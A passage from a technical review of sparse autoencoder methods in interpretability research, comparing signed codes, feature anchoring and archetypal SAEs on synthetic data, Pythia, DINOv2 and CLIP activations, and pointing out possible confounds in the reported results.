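Signed codes again made the dictionaries more consistent, but reconstruction got slightly worse. If many of these models' features varied in both directions, reconstruction should have improved, as it did on the synthetic data. The greater consistency is therefore weak evidence that signed codes match the models' features better.

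On Pythia, the overlap penalty lowered the overlap from 0.183 to 0.114, close to that of random directions. Code agreement rose from 0.398 to 0.472 when matching pursuit computed the codes, but fell from 0.631 to 0.526 with the SAE's own encoder. On DINOv2, code agreement rose with both methods.

The five-step encoder did the opposite of what it had done on synthetic data. It had the lowest error on both models but the least agreement between dictionaries and between active latents. None of the redesigns beat TopK on all three measures.

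Matching pursuit also gave less consistent codes than the SAEs' own encoders on real activations. The simple encoder is therefore unlikely to be the main reason these runs disagree. It may even help them agree by limiting which codes they can produce. Matching pursuit showed a similar pattern on SynthSAEBench, where it reconstructed the data best but recovered the features poorly.

Nelson and colleagues think the remaining problem is mostly optimisation, though the SAEs may also be too small, in their view. A third possibility is that many dictionaries fit real activations about equally well, and a stronger encoder can make use of more of them. To test this, one could take two signed-code SAEs that largely agree, give both a five-step encoder and continue training. If the dictionaries drifted apart as the loss fell, minimising the loss would itself be causing the disagreement. If they stayed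 close and their error fell as low as in the runs from random starts, those runs had probably reached different solutions of similar quality.

### Fixing some directions in advance

Feature anchoring, from Tang and colleagues, requires some prior knowledge of the features. It assigns a known direction, or anchor, to each of the first few latents and adds a penalty to the loss:

λ · (‖W_E − anchors‖² + ‖W_D − anchors‖²),

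where W_E and W_D here include only the encoder and decoder weights of those latents. Anchoring can remove spurious minima such as the one in the earlier two-feature example, because the anchored latent can no longer remain an equal blend of both features.

Anchored latents will agree between runs and match their anchors almost by definition. Tang and colleagues tested whether the other latents improve too, using some of the 1,000 true features in their synthetic data as anchors and scoring only the rest. Recovery rose from 84.9% to 87.6% for TopK, from 84.8% to 89.4% for BatchTopK and from 83.7% to 87.3% for Matryoshka. This is direct evidence of better recovery, but the gains are small for a method that is given some of the true features.

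Choosing a better k helped TopK more than anchoring did. Each data point had 10 active features on average. Without anchoring, TopK recovered 86.7% of the features at k = 128, 93.9% at k = 64 and all of them at k = 32. Anchoring added 1.3 percentage points at k = 128 and nothing at the lower values. Much of the error that anchoring corrected in TopK may therefore have come from allowing too many active latents.

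JumpReLU gained much more, rising from 11.8% to 74.8% on data where each feature seems to have been active only 0.5% of the time. The largest reported gain was for the ReLU SAE, from 0% to 100% in a test with 800 features, but it is hard to trust because Tang and colleagues report an average best similarity of only 0.436 for the same anchored SAE. That average is incompatible with 100% recovery if recovery requires a similarity above 0.95, as it does in their main test.

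For real data, they used embeddings of ImageNet photographs from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. They used each image class's average embedding as a stand-in for a true feature and anchored 30 latents to class averages. The share of class averages that the TopK SAE recovered rose from 0% to 24%, and the average best similarity rose from 0.517 to 0.851.

This does not show that the SAE discovered the other classes. The average embeddings of two similar dog breeds may be nearly parallel, so a latent anchored to one could also count as a match for the other. Scoring the 30 anchors without training an SAE would show how much of the gain comes from this overlap.

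Tang and colleagues did not measure agreement between seeds. A useful control would be to anchor some latents to random directions. If agreement among the other latents rose as much as with true anchors, the increase would not depend on the anchors being correct.

### Building atoms from the data

Archetypal SAEs restrict every atom to the convex hull of the data, which is the set of all weighted averages of data points with nonnegative weights. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) first summarise the data with 32,000 cluster centres to make this practical. Each atom is a weighted average of these centres, and training adjusts the weights. A relaxed version lets each atom move a small distance outside the hull.

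They used several methods to train dictionaries of 2,000 atoms on DINOv2 activations. Two of the methods are versions of nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF), an older family. Coherence is the largest similarity between two atoms in the same dictionary. Stable rank is low when many atoms share a strong common direction.

| Method | Explained variance | Agreement between runs | Coherence | Stable rank |
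|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 SAE | 0.839 | 0.710 | 0.838 | 86.8 |
| TopK SAE | 0.895 | 0.542 | 0.728 | 141.6 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.674 | 0.925 | 0.999 | 5.4 |
| Convex NMF | 0.555 | 0.933 | 0.999 | 6.7 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.893 | 0.927 | 0.973 | 5.9 |

Runs of the relaxed archetypal SAE agreed with each other far more than runs of TopK did, with almost the same explained variance. Fel and colleagues attribute this to the geometric constraint, but at least two other explanations are possible.

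The three methods with the highest agreement between runs also have the lowest stable ranks. In the archetypal dictionary, one direction accounts for about 17% of the atoms' total squared length, compared with 0.7% for TopK. Atoms that share a large component resemble one another even when the rest of each atom is unrelated, which raises the similarity between runs. Removing the shared direction before matching would make the comparison fairer.

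Second, the runs may start from the same atoms. In the published code outline, each atom starts at one cluster centre, in a fixed order. If all runs use the same centres, the seed does not change the starting dictionary. An ordinary TopK SAE that starts from the same centres would be the right control. Computing new centres for each run would also help.

The constraint may also be weaker than it sounds, limiting the atoms' lengths but not their directions. Fel and colleagues standardised the data, which normally makes the average zero. If they computed the cluster centres afterwards, zero lies inside the hull. Short atoms can then point in any direction the centres span, and larger codes can make up for their length.

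If the data are uncentred, the hull can exclude a true atom. Suppose the true atoms a and b are at right angles, but b never occurs without a, so the only data points are a and a + b. Every atom in the hull then lies on the line segment between those two points. The atom closest to b is a + b, with a similarity of 0.71, so all runs could agree on a + b without recovering b.

A stable archetypal dictionary does not guarantee stable codes either. A coherence of 0.973 means that at least two atoms are only about 13 degrees apart. At least when the SAE uses them for the same input, atoms this close cause the problem that Nelson and colleagues' overlap penalty is meant to prevent.

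Fel and colleagues also compared the atoms with the directions that a trained image classifier uses for its classes. For ResNet50 with about 32,000 atoms, the average similarity between a class direction and its nearest atom was 0.31 for TopK and 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. But the archetypal SAE also scored 0.62 with 512 atoms, too few for each of the 1,000 classes to have its own. This suggests that the atoms and class directions share a common component, rather than that the SAE found each class separately. Scoring the cluster centres in the same way would show how much training adds.

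The best evidence for recovery comes from images with known contents. Fel and colleagues made 12 sets of collages, each drawing on 9 to 20 possible objects, with four objects per image. They gave each SAE one latent per possible object and tested how well the best latent for each object detected it. Agreement between runs could not raise the score. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAEs made far fewer errors than TopK: average accuracy was 81% for TopK, 95% for the strict archetypal version and 94% for the relaxed one. Gains were similar on three other vision models. If all objects were equally common, a detector that always answered "absent" would be right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20.

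However, detection can be good even when the atom points in the wrong direction, and these dictionaries had at most 20 atoms. The earlier synthetic data with 3,200 features would be a harder test because each point mixes so many features that few cluster centres would lie close to a single true atom.
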